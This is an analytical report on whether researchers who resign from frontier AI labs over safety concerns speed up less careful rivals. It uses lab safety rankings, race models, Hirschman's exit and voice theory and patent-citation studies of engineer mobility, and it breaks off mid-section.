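# Whether safety-motivated resignations speed up less careful AI developers

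## The claim, and what counts as a less careful developer

Some researchers have resigned from the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems because they considered the work, or their employer's way of doing it, too dangerous. In September 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that a researcher had left Anthropic, one of the leading companies, with a warning that AI companies were gambling with lives. A resignation is safety-motivated if the person left voluntarily and said, at or near the time, that a main reason was concern about AI risk or the employer's handling of it. In this report, "leavers" are people who resigned in this way, and "movers" are other people who change jobs.

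One objection to these resignations is that they add to the danger by helping less careful competitors. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework to slow development, in which they said that no company was in a position to slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. When companies compete this closely, one researcher may make a difference. Companies prize the very few people able to direct AI research, even while they automate more of it, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). One of these people might resign in alarm and some months later join a rival that does less to control its models. However sincere the person was, the rival would then speed up, and the more careful former employer would fall behind or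 cut corners to keep pace.

The reply to this objection is that somebody who gives up one of the best-paid jobs in technology over safety is unlikely to ignore safety when choosing the next one. On this view, most leavers go to a more careful employer or stop building frontier models. If a reputation for care attracts scarce staff, each leaver who chooses an employer for that reason strengthens the careful company and gives competitors a reason to imitate it. Lazzaro (May 2024) suggested in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* that a company's position on safety might be starting to matter to recruits. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, advocates a "race to the top" in which companies compete to build safer systems (Fortune, 2025).

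Which of the two positions is right depends on how much knowledge moves with a person, where people go when they resign, and how their departure affects the company they left. These questions need separate answers, because a great deal of knowledge could move with each person and still not cause the alleged harm if those who resign hardly ever join less careful rivals.

### The original argument and the step it lacks

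The objection grew out of an argument about capabilities staff, the people who make models more powerful, rather than people who resign over safety. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, which Nikola Jurkovic posted on the web forum LessWrong sometime between November 2023 and May 2024, considers a "conditional pause", in which a developer of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most work) voluntarily stops work once its models reach some level of danger. Jurkovic expected such a pause to anger capabilities staff, who tend to have the highest status and long track records and so could rally their colleagues. They also have "insider information and special skills" that would probably speed up any developer still at work.

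Jurkovic concluded that a developer that foresees the exodus has a strong incentive never to pause, and that one that pauses anyway loses staff to developers that do not. These departures also harm everyone else, because the departing staff help more companies reach the dangerous stage of development that the pause was supposed to avoid. The post's proposed remedies include early warning of a likely pause, a standing plan for reassigning people, paid time off, and pause commitments between companies. A commenter added that developers should pay staff mainly in money that keeps its value during a pause, since a share of future profits would lose most of its worth.

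Jurkovic was reasoning about incentives and offered no data. The post opens with a disclaimer that its author knows "approximately nothing" about how these companies govern themselves. Another commenter doubted that talent would stay scarce, and argued that skilled people were few because only a few thousand had ever had the chance to experiment on large computing clusters, and that tens of thousands more would learn in time. The point is fair in the long run, but companies were still competing hard for a small group of researchers in 2026.

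Jurkovic could point to a recent precedent. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft promised jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to join him. Within days, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Altman returned as chief executive within a week, and the mass move never happened.

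The staff threatened to leave over the directors' competence and judgment and the way they had removed Altman, not over safety. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* quotes these complaints. Any worry about the pace of the work was on the board's side. Anonymous sources cited by Fortune (2023) described a disagreement between Altman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a board member, over how fast to commercialize AI and how to reduce harm to the public. Sutskever later signed the letter too. The episode is good evidence that nearly a whole workforce can threaten to change employers at once, but it isn't evidence about where people who leave over safety concerns go.

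The argument about pauses has the same gap when it is applied to people who resign over safety. Capabilities researchers who quit a paused developer want to continue their work, so they look for a company that is still doing it, as Jurkovic feared. People who resign over safety leave because the work has not stopped, which gives them a reason to avoid the fastest and least cautious companies. Anyone who extends the argument to them must explain why they would end up at those companies anyway.

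A safety-motivated resignation could help a less careful developer in several ways. The leaver may need the income, or may have skills that only a handful of companies can use. They may misjudge how careful a new employer is, or the employer may become less careful after they join. Someone who leaves the most careful frontier developer can only take another frontier job at a less careful one. Finally, even if every leaver chose well, harm could come from know-how passing from a careful employer to a less careful one through later job moves, publication or copying.

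A related worry is that people who resign may start a new competitor. *It's time for safety conscious researchers to leave Anthropic*, an April Fools' post on the Effective Altruism Forum, urges worried staff to leave and found a safer company "in the race", as if nobody had ever thought of this. The joke is that Anthropic began when researchers worried about safety left OpenAI. The fictional company has a voluntary safety policy with enough "wiggle room" to drop it if competition gets too fierce. The post is satire, so it isn't evidence of what such founders do, but it raises a serious concern that joining or founding a more careful developer may do harm if that developer then pushes all the others to go faster.

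### Frontier developers and what people take from them

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind lead. Meta and xAI also compete in the United States, as do Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China. Lists of the main developers often include the French company Mistral, though it is further from the front. Some of these companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Knowledge built into such a model leaks onward to rivals without anybody changing jobs.

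People who leave such a company take know-how with them, meaning the skills and knowledge they gained from the work, whether or not these were written down. Part of it is general skill. A commentary published by Brookings, the Washington research institute, describes staff who manage clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, know in detail how the hardware behaves and understand the mathematics deeply. Standout researchers earn $5 million a year or more, and companies cannot quickly find others because the doctorates behind this kind of work take years. Much of the skill is tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and so moves between companies mainly when people do.

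A researcher may also know specific unpublished results, such as a change to the training method that makes a model cheaper to train. The researcher can pass these on in a sentence or two, but for the same reason they are the part of the researcher's knowledge that an employer can most easily claim as a trade secret. They also go out of date, probably within months, because the field moves so fast.

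Knowledge of what failed is a less obvious asset than knowledge of what worked, but it may be worth as much. Companies rarely publish their failed approaches. If a team has spent four months and a large computing budget on an approach that didn't work, a former member can save a new employer the same time and money by advising against it, without having to reveal anything that looks like a secret. It is hard to see how a contract could prevent this without keeping the person out of the industry.

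Economists have studied how much of this arrives in practice, largely through patents. It must also depend on the job. A person who tested models for dangerous behavior has different know-how from one who ran the training of the largest model, and the tester's know-how might well increase a new employer's care as much as its speed. But the distinction is blurred because, as another commenter on Jurkovic's post observed, many techniques that make a model safer also make it more capable.

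### Ranking developers by carefulness

A developer is less careful than another if it does less, on a stated measure, to find and limit the dangers of its models. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment (making a model's aims match what people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. A developer can therefore be more careful than its rivals and still fall short of what its own senior staff think necessary.

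The most detailed public comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the Summer 2026 edition, published in July, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The table gives the overall result and three of the areas.

| Developer | Overall grade (score) | Winter 2025 grade | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
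|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | not graded | F | F | F |

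The large gaps in this table are more reliable than the small ones. Three companies score clearly above the rest, and anyone who leaves one of them for xAI or DeepSeek is moving to a much less careful developer. A move from OpenAI to Google DeepMind is much harder to classify. OpenAI missed a C+ by two hundredths of a point, and each expert chose how to weight the indicators. The Institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the experts disagreed. The ranking can also change enough within six months to mislead someone choosing an employer. In the half year before July 2026, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

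A simpler comparison is whether a company has published a safety framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published one, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have not. But companies do change these commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to certain danger levels, in some cases by making the pledge depend on what competitors do. The Institute also found that OpenAI's leadership can override the company's Safety Advisory Group.

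Outside reviews would be better evidence, since the company does not write them. They remain uneven. The Institute praised OpenAI for its external testing and Anthropic for its commitment to third-party audits, but found that the frameworks sometimes lack genuinely independent audits. More reviews are on the way. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors. A company that picks and pays its auditor will presumably keep some influence over the result.

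Rankings disagree mainly because they measure different things. The Index covers the conduct of companies, and its scores do not certify how safely a given model performs in use, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) pointed out. Tests of the models can rank companies differently. FAR.AI, a research organization, reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the safeguards on an Anthropic and an OpenAI model withstood attacks while those on a Google and an xAI model failed, which puts Google level with xAI, four places below it in the Index. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a newer tracker that compares how models behave when they act on their own as agents, and open-weight models do worst. A company's conduct is probably the better guide to the effect of a job move, because a recruit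 works on future models and the tests cover only existing ones.

A company's account of itself can't settle which developers are less careful. Anthropic presents itself as the developer that sets an example of caution, and Amodei has noted that it was the first to publish a policy of this kind. It ranks first in the Index, but it is also among the companies that weakened their pause pledges, and the experts criticized it for "questionable military engagements". Marks, posting in a personal capacity and not for Anthropic, wrote that companies keep building partly out of fear of "less responsible" competitors, in remarks quoted by Fortune. Any developer can have this fear, whatever its rank, because each can name a rival it considers worse.

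Each person who leaves also has their own ranking of developers, which may not match the Index. Someone who cares most about military uses may place Anthropic lower than the experts did. Someone who cares only about losing control of advanced AI will see that the three leaders' grades in that area range from D to D+, and may conclude that the choice among them hardly matters. Mrinank Sharma led the Safeguards Research team at Anthropic, the company ranked highest in the Index. He resigned in February 2026 and wrote of having "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). He did not say exactly why he resigned, so counting his departure as safety-motivated takes some interpretation.

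The two rankings are relevant to different claims. The reply predicts leavers' motives, so a fair test is whether they choose employers they consider more careful. The objection is about consequences, so it depends on whether the new employer is in fact more reckless, even if the leaver believes otherwise. If a leaver misjudges the new employer, the same job can fit both the reply and the objection.

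## How one resignation could change each developer's speed

Long before the AI industry existed, economists knew that people who change companies take knowledge with them. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Kenneth Arrow (1962) concluded that competing firms would probably spend too little on research, partly because a firm that pays for new knowledge has trouble keeping it to itself. Information costs very little to copy, any productive use reveals at least some of it, and people who move between firms spread more. Patents and similar rights only partly prevent this, because it is hard to define one piece of information and distinguish it from similar ones.

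Arrow gives the example of a metal found to withstand high heat. An inventor who then starts testing chemically related metals is already using the discovery, without copying anything. A researcher who changes employers can similarly help the new one by mentioning that an approach worked and leaving colleagues to find the details. Arrow also noted that buyers cannot judge the value of information until they have it, by which point they have it for free. Hiring partly avoids this problem, since the firm pays for the person's time and learns later which parts of the know-how are useful.

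A knowledge spillover occurs when one firm benefits from knowledge that another paid to create. Arrow considered the free spread of existing knowledge efficient, but saw a drawback in that it weakened the incentive to produce more. For dangerous technology, both judgments may be reversed, because a spillover that helps a careless developer build faster can harm everyone else, and a weaker incentive to make models more powerful might be welcome.

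### A formula for the gain to less careful rivals

A simple formula, devised for this report, separates the ways a departure can help less careful developers. Someone leaves a frontier developer (the source) and may or may not join another. The table lists the relevant factors, with invented numbers for a leaver and for an ordinary mover.

| Symbol | Meaning | Leaver | Ordinary mover |
|---|---|---|---|
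| q_L | Chance of joining a less careful developer | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| q_C | Chance of joining a careful developer | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| g | Days of work that the hire saves the hiring developer | 4 | 4 |
| r | Share of that saving that later reaches less careful developers | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| d | Days that the vacancy costs the source | 3 | 3 |

The expected gain to less careful rivals, in days, is

G = g(q_L + r q_C)

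The term g × q_L is the direct gain from the person joining a less careful developer. The rest of G is onward leakage, from know-how that reaches a less careful developer through a careful one. People who leave frontier development altogether add nothing to G. With these numbers, they make up 45 percent of leavers and 10 percent of ordinary movers.

For the leaver, G is 4 × (0.10 + 0.15 × 0.45), or 0.67 days. For the ordinary mover it is 4 × (0.50 + 0.15 × 0.40), or 2.24 days, more than three times as much. About two fifths of the leaver's total, 0.27 days, comes through careful employers, so less careful developers would still gain something even if no leaver joined them. The leaver's 0.67 days is also an average of very different outcomes, since one leaver in ten gives less careful rivals the full four days and the rest give them no direct help.

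The source also loses time until somebody takes over the departed person's work, which is the vacancy effect. If the source is the careful developer and has a single, less careful rival, its lead shrinks by G + d, or 3.67 days. Three of those days come from the vacancy, and the source would lose them even if the researcher left AI work altogether. The objection is about the know-how carried to rivals, which accounts for less than a fifth of the loss.

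If the source is the less careful developer, the vacancy slows the company that the objection concerns. Less careful developers as a group then gain 0.67 days and lose 3, so they end up 2.33 days slower. A careful developer that might hire the leaver has a 45 percent chance of saving four days, an average saving of 1.8 days, of which 0.27 leak back. Its expected lead over the source grows by about four and a half days. Most frontier developers are more careful than some rivals and less careful than others, so one resignation can narrow one gap and widen another.

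The result depends heavily on two of the invented numbers, q_L and g. The next table gives G in days for different values of each, with q_C fixed at 0.45 and r at 0.15.

| Chance of joining a less careful developer (q_L) | g = 1 | g = 4 | g = 20 | g = 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 1.35 | 8.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 3.35 | 20.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.32 | 1.27 | 6.35 | 38.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.57 | 2.27 | 11.35 | 68.10 |

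A leaver helps less careful rivals as much as the ordinary mover does only if q_L is about 0.49, so any realistic difference in where the two groups go noticeably changes G. g matters even more because it can vary so much from person to person. A saving of a few days may be about right for most staff, but somebody who knows about a four-month dead end might save a new employer 120 days. In that case, even a leaver with a 10 percent chance of joining a less careful developer gives such developers an expected 20 days. With q_L at 0.10, know-how accounts for more of the loss than the vacancy does once g passes about 18 days.

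If onward leakage were complete (r = 1), so that everything a careful developer learned from a recruit soon reached its less careful rivals, the leaver's G would be 2.2 days and the ordinary mover's 3.6. Choosing a careful employer would then make no difference, and leavers would do less harm than ordinary movers only because more of them quit the industry.

### What would have happened if the person had stayed

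The saving g should include only what rivals would not have learned anyway. Every released model reveals something about how its developer built it, which fits Arrow's remark that productive use reveals information. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes AI knowledge as leaky and says competitors rapidly copy it, reverse-engineer it or distill it (train a model on another model's output). If rivals would soon have picked up half of what the leaver knows, g falls from four days to two, and G falls to about a third of a day.

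The person might also have left later for ordinary reasons. Suppose a worried researcher who stays has a 30 percent chance of moving within a few years for better pay or a better project, and is as likely as an ordinary mover to end up somewhere less careful. Less careful rivals can then expect to gain 0.30 × 2.24 days, or 0.67 days, the same as they gain from the resignation. On these numbers, persuading the researcher to stay would not reduce the help that rivals can expect. It would only spare the researcher's current employer an earlier vacancy. How much that vacancy matters depends on who fills it, a question that people on internet forums dispute.

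The number of days a safety specialist saves a developer is also a poor measure of their effect, because they may add care as well as speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) allows a rough comparison of the two. It models the period in which AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field, and assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if developers go at full speed. In that scenario, an extra month of safety knowledge at the start would remove about 8 percent of the cumulative danger, while getting through the period a month sooner would add about 6 percent. A recruit who saved a developer the same number of days on safety research and capability research would therefore leave the danger about the same or slightly lower.

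Gan chose these inputs as illustrations, not estimates, so they show only that extra care could plausibly offset extra speed. A developer might also treat better safety methods as a reason to move faster, which would cancel some of the benefit.

### Why a shorter lead could mean fewer precautions

The objection assumes that a careful developer with a smaller lead will take fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models when this would happen, with several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and some maximum µ, then chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

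A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities and the strongest team leads the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by going below s − Δ, so the most it can expect from winning is just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. These are equal when s = Δ/e, which is the highest level of safety the leader can choose without the runner-up gaining by undercutting it.

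With e = 1 and a lead of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If the lead shrinks to 0.4, the chance rises to 60 percent. A leader whose lead is greater than e takes full precautions and can lose some of that lead without becoming less safe. These units do not convert into days, so we cannot use the model to estimate how losing 3.67 days would change the risk. In the model, though, the same loss raises the chance of disaster only if the runner-up is close.

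Armstrong and colleagues also asked what happens when teams know less. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from their formulas with µ = 2 and e = 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Three teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 33% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 50% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 53% |

In this model, disaster generally becomes more likely as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. Teams that know only their own capability take large risks only if they are weak, and weak teams seldom win. When teams know every team's capability, even a strong one takes risks if the runner-up is close. More knowledge can instead reduce the danger when enmity and µ are both low. With two teams and both values at 0.5, for example, the formulas give a 67 percent chance of disaster when teams know every team's capability and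 78 percent when each knows only its own. This matters for resignations because a researcher who changes employers brings a good idea of the old employer's progress.

The result about knowledge is less certain than the result about closeness. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, objected that in the original model the team with the highest score always wins. They added luck, so that a team slightly behind still has a fair chance. Rivals who learn each other's capabilities may then compete less if they find they are far apart, or cut their precautions sharply if they find they are close. Overall, full knowledge was safer than private knowledge, except in races where a small lead almost guarantees victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein, who said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic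 bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one.

Teams in the original model also choose their precautions once and cannot react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. A disaster becomes possible when the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader pauses at a certain distance ahead of safety research until either that research or its rival catches up. When the firms are level and not too far ahead of safety research, both pause. A follower that catches up with a recruit's help therefore need not set off a race, although it would in the original model. Fudenberg and Koh also found that restraint is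 harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, since a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival can respond. In that case, news of a firm's progress from a former employee might help sustain restraint.

For resignations, the most serious limit of Armstrong and colleagues' model is that all the teams in it have the same values, so the winner takes few precautions only because of the state of the race. The model therefore conflicts with the formula above when the less careful developer is in front and loses a researcher. Under the formula, the delay is a benefit, but in the model, the shorter lead makes the developer cut its precautions further. Which is right depends on whether the developer's carelessness comes from its leadership or from competition, and it probably comes from both.

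There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played in pairs. In each round, a player could develop safely and advance one step, or develop unsafely and advance one and a half. The unsafe choice gave a larger immediate payoff but added to the player's own risk of a setback. Players chose it more often after their opponent had done so, and those behind chose it more often than those ahead.

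The effect of a rival's unsafe choice appeared in every version of the analysis. The effect of position was weaker. Among pairs who had both just played safe, it was statistically significant in one version but not in another. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after the data had failed to support the hypotheses they registered in advance. Each player also bore the risk alone, rather than facing a disaster that everyone shares. Still, the results suggest that a careful developer set back by a vacancy might itself become less careful. Armstrong and colleagues describe a different danger, in which the leader cuts precautions because a rival is close.

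### Leavers who found a new developer

The formula assumes a fixed list of developers, so it cannot cover someone who resigns and founds a new one. The founder brings know-how to the new company, which also competes for staff, money and customers, and all the other developers may change their behavior in response.

In the race model, a third team raises the chance of disaster in every row of the table above. Armstrong and colleagues found one exception. When teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams make the race safer, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks. In most other models, more competitors mean more danger. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that splitting a fixed pool of industry resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety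 to speed. In Gan's model, each additional developer gives the others a stronger reason to race.

A founder could reply that the new company will be more careful than the rest. The race model can't account for this because its teams are all alike. The new company would have to be careful enough to offset the competitive pressure it adds on everyone else, and none of these papers estimates how careful that is.

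Gan also found a case in which leakage slows every developer down. If all developers published their capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so none would gain anything by racing. In the main scenario, they would then take 69 months to get through a period that otherwise takes them 18. One researcher's job move is very different, because the know-how reaches only one rival, late and incomplete. Gan adds that even real open releases fall short of this case, since they come with delays and developers keep some research private. But the result suggests that a steady flow of people in all directions might do less harm than a flow from careful developers to careless ones.

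### Why those who care most may leave first

The formula doesn't account for who leaves, and a theory by the economist Albert Hirschman explains why this may be a mistake. He set it out in a 1970 book, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, and returned to it in a work of the same name (Hirschman, 1980). When an organization gets worse, its members or customers can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Loyalty makes people put off leaving, which gives voice more time to work.

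The people who care most about quality tend to notice a decline early and mind it most. If they have somewhere better to go, they are likely to leave first, even though they would have been the most determined critics if they had stayed. In the book's best-known example, a public school gets worse and the parents who care most about education move their children to private schools. The public school then loses the parents who would have pressed it to improve.

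Applied to AI developers, the theory implies that the staff who care most about safety are more likely than their colleagues to leave. This supports the reply to the objection, since such people should be unusually reluctant to join a less careful company. The source may also lose more than three days of work, because these departures leave it with staff who are, on average, less worried about safety.

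In the later essay, Hirschman argued that people are readier to speak up when the public interest is at stake. Car buyers who dislike a model's styling switch to another make, but they complain if it has a safety defect. He described how, in the early 1970s, universities that held shares in companies with objectionable policies generally kept the shares and used their influence on management. A book that grew out of the debate at Yale recommended selling only after other attempts had failed. By the same reasoning, worried researchers would argue inside the company first and resign when that failed. This is compatible with the theory in the 1970 book, since they might still give up sooner than colleagues who never worried much.

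Hirschman thought voice (complaining) was especially valuable when the producer does not know how to make a good product either, because a complaint provides detailed information and a silent departure provides hardly any. This applies well to AI safety, since no developer yet knows how to make very capable models reliably safe. Leavers, who by definition give their reasons, provide more information than people who leave silently. Critics of the theory have long pointed out that people can combine voice with exit (leaving), and a researcher who resigns with a public warning does so.

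Hirschman also described a market in which exit achieves nothing. Dissatisfied customers switch among equally bad suppliers, and each supplier gains customers as fast as it loses them, so it may never learn that anything is wrong. Something similar could happen if worried researchers only move among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose grades for existential safety are about equally poor. Each company could then replace the researchers it loses with worried researchers from the other two.

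## What patent citations show about engineers who change employers

The formula above used an invented number for g, the days of work that a recruit saves the hiring developer. Economists and management researchers have tried for decades to measure something close to it, mostly in industries that patent heavily. They usually rely on the earlier patents that each US patent cites.

### How a citation traces an idea

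Anyone who applies for a US patent has to name the earlier inventions they know of that are relevant to their own. A patent examiner checks the list and may add to it. The patent also gives the inventors' names and locations, the firm that owns it, its technical field and its date, which researchers can use to trace an inventor's career. If an engineer is named on a patent owned by firm A in 1984 and on one owned by firm B in 1988, the engineer presumably changed employers in between. If firm B's patents then start to cite the 1984 patent, the engineer probably brought the idea to firm B.

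Firm B might have cited that patent anyway, because it was good or because the whole industry was heading in the same direction. Researchers therefore pick a control patent from the same technical field and about the same date that has no connection with the move. If firm B cites the engineer's old patent more often than the control, the difference is a rough estimate of the move's effect. The estimate is less reliable when the two patents are poorly matched, which can happen because the patent office's technical fields can be broad.

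In *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks*, Almeida and Kogut (1999) used patent citations to test whether semiconductor knowledge stays near where it originates. It did so only in some regions, where engineers often moved between local firms and seldom left the area.

A comparison of regions can't fully separate the effect of job moves from the effects of other things neighboring firms share, such as suppliers, conferences and friendships. But job moves were unusually common in Silicon Valley. According to the regional economist AnnaLee Saxenian, its electronics firms lost more than 35 percent of their employees in an average year in the 1970s, and some small firms lost 59 percent. Several frontier AI developers now work in and around the valley, so onward leakage among them may well be higher than the 15 percent assumed in the formula. But rivals there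 would probably have heard some of what a leaver knows from somebody else.

### Lagging chip firms that hired from the leaders

The objection to safety-motivated resignations is that a lagging developer could catch up by hiring the leaders' staff. Korean and Taiwanese chip firms caught up this way in the 1980s and 1990s. Neither country received a US semiconductor patent in 1983, but in 1997 Korea received 386 and Taiwan 267, compared with 155 for Germany.

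Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Mobility of Engineers and International Knowledge Transfer*, looked for engineers who had patented first in the United States and later in Korea or Taiwan. They found 78 probable matches by name and kept 28 after checking each career. After moving, these 28 engineers filed 82 patents containing 572 citations. Of the cited patents, 8.39 percent belonged to the engineer's former US employer, compared with 3.49 percent of the control patents. That is about 48 citations instead of the expected 20. The engineers also cited their former region slightly more than the controls would predict, but the difference was not statistically significant. They seem to have brought their old firm's knowledge with them, but not much of the surrounding region's.

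Twenty-eight extra citations are slim evidence for explaining the rise of two national industries. All 82 patents also listed an engineer who had moved, so the test cannot show whether anyone else at the new firm learned anything.

Song and colleagues learned more from interviews in both countries. When Samsung entered the memory chip business in 1983, NEC, Toshiba, Texas Instruments and Intel all refused to license their technology to it. Micron, then a start-up in financial trouble, sold Samsung its designs but was very reluctant to reveal the know-how behind them. Samsung opened a laboratory in Silicon Valley and hired experienced engineers, many of them Korean, from IBM, Intel and other US firms. Korean companies paid some of these recruits three or four times as much as their own chief executives.

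Competitors had predicted that Samsung would need more than three years to produce a 64-kilobit chip, but its laboratory mastered the licensed design within six months. Ten months later it had its own design for the next generation, which was considered better than Micron's. In 1994 Samsung became the first company to develop a 256-megabit chip, with a team whose leader had once advised Intel.

Korean chip firms also gained knowledge in ways other than hiring. Between 1983 and 1988 they signed 101 licensing agreements, and the makers of their equipment taught them a good deal about manufacturing. Samsung also spent 12.6 percent of its sales on research in 1987 and employed 966 researchers. Song and colleagues concluded that the recruits could contribute so much because both countries had invested in their own research from the start. A lagging AI developer would presumably also need a competent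 team and a lot of computing power before a recruit from a leading company could save it much time.

In the Korean case, know-how that began in US firms also spread from Samsung to its rivals through a second round of job moves. When Hyundai tried to hire two of Samsung's key engineers, Samsung's chairman asked the president of Korea to step in, and the president made both engineers go back. Some junior engineers still moved to Hyundai and LG and took Samsung's most advanced technology with them.

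By 1998 engineers returning to Taiwan had founded 109 of the 222 Taiwanese firms in the Hsinchu science park. Morris Chang, a former senior vice president of Texas Instruments, led the creation of the chip manufacturer TSMC in 1987. The state helped these founders a great deal and paid for research institutes and for bilingual schools for the returnees' children.

*Learning-by-Hiring* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003), a companion study of engineers who left US firms for foreign ones, found that hiring was more likely to transfer knowledge when the hiring firm was less tied to its own past technology, when the engineer's expertise was far from what the firm already knew, and when the engineer worked outside the firm's core field. Moves within a country and moves between countries seemed to transfer knowledge about equally well.

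A move between two leading AI developers does not fit these conditions well, because both already train similar models in similar ways. A move to a young developer with few settled methods fits better, and is closer to the case that worries people who make the objection. The conditions also fit a safety specialist's move to a company that does hardly any safety research. If the chip industry is a guide, such a company might learn more from the specialist about safety, where it knows little, than about capabilities, where it already has experts.

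A more recent example suggests that a lagging firm may not need strong research of its own. Schaefer (2023) found in *Give us ideas* that the Chinese company Huawei hired experienced people abroad and had them transfer complex ideas to China, where it lacked the ability to develop them itself. Schaefer thinks that growing firms might first become competitive on the world market this way and build their own capacity for innovation later.

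### Who uses the recruit's ideas

Researchers often use "learning by hiring" to mean any knowledge that a firm gains by recruiting. The phrase is more useful if it covers only what new colleagues learn from the recruit, because a firm can benefit from a recruit's ideas for years without anyone else there learning them.

Singh and Agrawal (2010), in *Recruiting for Ideas*, measured the two separately. They selected 3,976 single-inventor US patents, applied for between 1981 and 1990 across all technical fields, whose inventor later moved to another firm. They paired each with a control patent from the same field and year, by an inventor at a different firm who stayed there for the next 12 years. Then they counted how often the hiring firm cited each patent in each of those 12 years.

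Earlier studies had generally compared citations only after the move. That can mislead because a firm may hire an inventor whose ideas it already uses, and some of the later citations would then have come anyway. Singh and Agrawal therefore compared the change in citations from before the move to after it. The table gives the average number of citations each patent received per year from the hiring firm.

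| | Before the move | After the move | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruits' earlier patents | 0.0140 | 0.0396 | 0.0256 |
| Control patents | 0.0051 | 0.0061 | 0.0010 |
| Difference | 0.0089 | 0.0335 | 0.0246 |

The rates are tiny because each one counts citations from one firm to one patent. Before the move, the hiring firms made about one citation a year for every 71 of their future recruits' patents. Afterward, they made about one for every 25. Citations to the control patents also rose slightly, perhaps because the hiring firms were turning toward those technical fields anyway. Subtracting that rise leaves an increase of 0.0246 citations per patent per year.

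A regression that also allowed for lasting differences between individual patents estimated the rise at 0.0283 citations a year, or 202 percent of the starting rate of 0.0140. The hiring firms' use of the recruits' ideas therefore roughly tripled. Looking only at the years after the move would have given 484 percent.

Hiring firms had begun to cite the recruits' patents more often in the two years before the recruits arrived, so something besides the move may have contributed to the rise in citations. Singh and Agrawal built a second sample of 2,543 pairs that they also matched on earlier citations, the inventor's patenting record and how long the patent took to be granted. In this sample, the increase before the move disappeared, and the rise after the move was 0.0296 citations a year, almost the same as in the first sample.

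The percentage increase varies much more between samples than the absolute increase. In the stricter sample, hiring firms had cited the recruits' patents only 0.0022 times a year before the move, so a rise of 0.0296 is more than 13 times the starting rate. The 202 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to how much a typical recruit adds, though the finding that firms use a recruit's ideas more after the move looks well supported.

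The next table uses the stricter sample to divide the rise in citations by who produced the citing patents.

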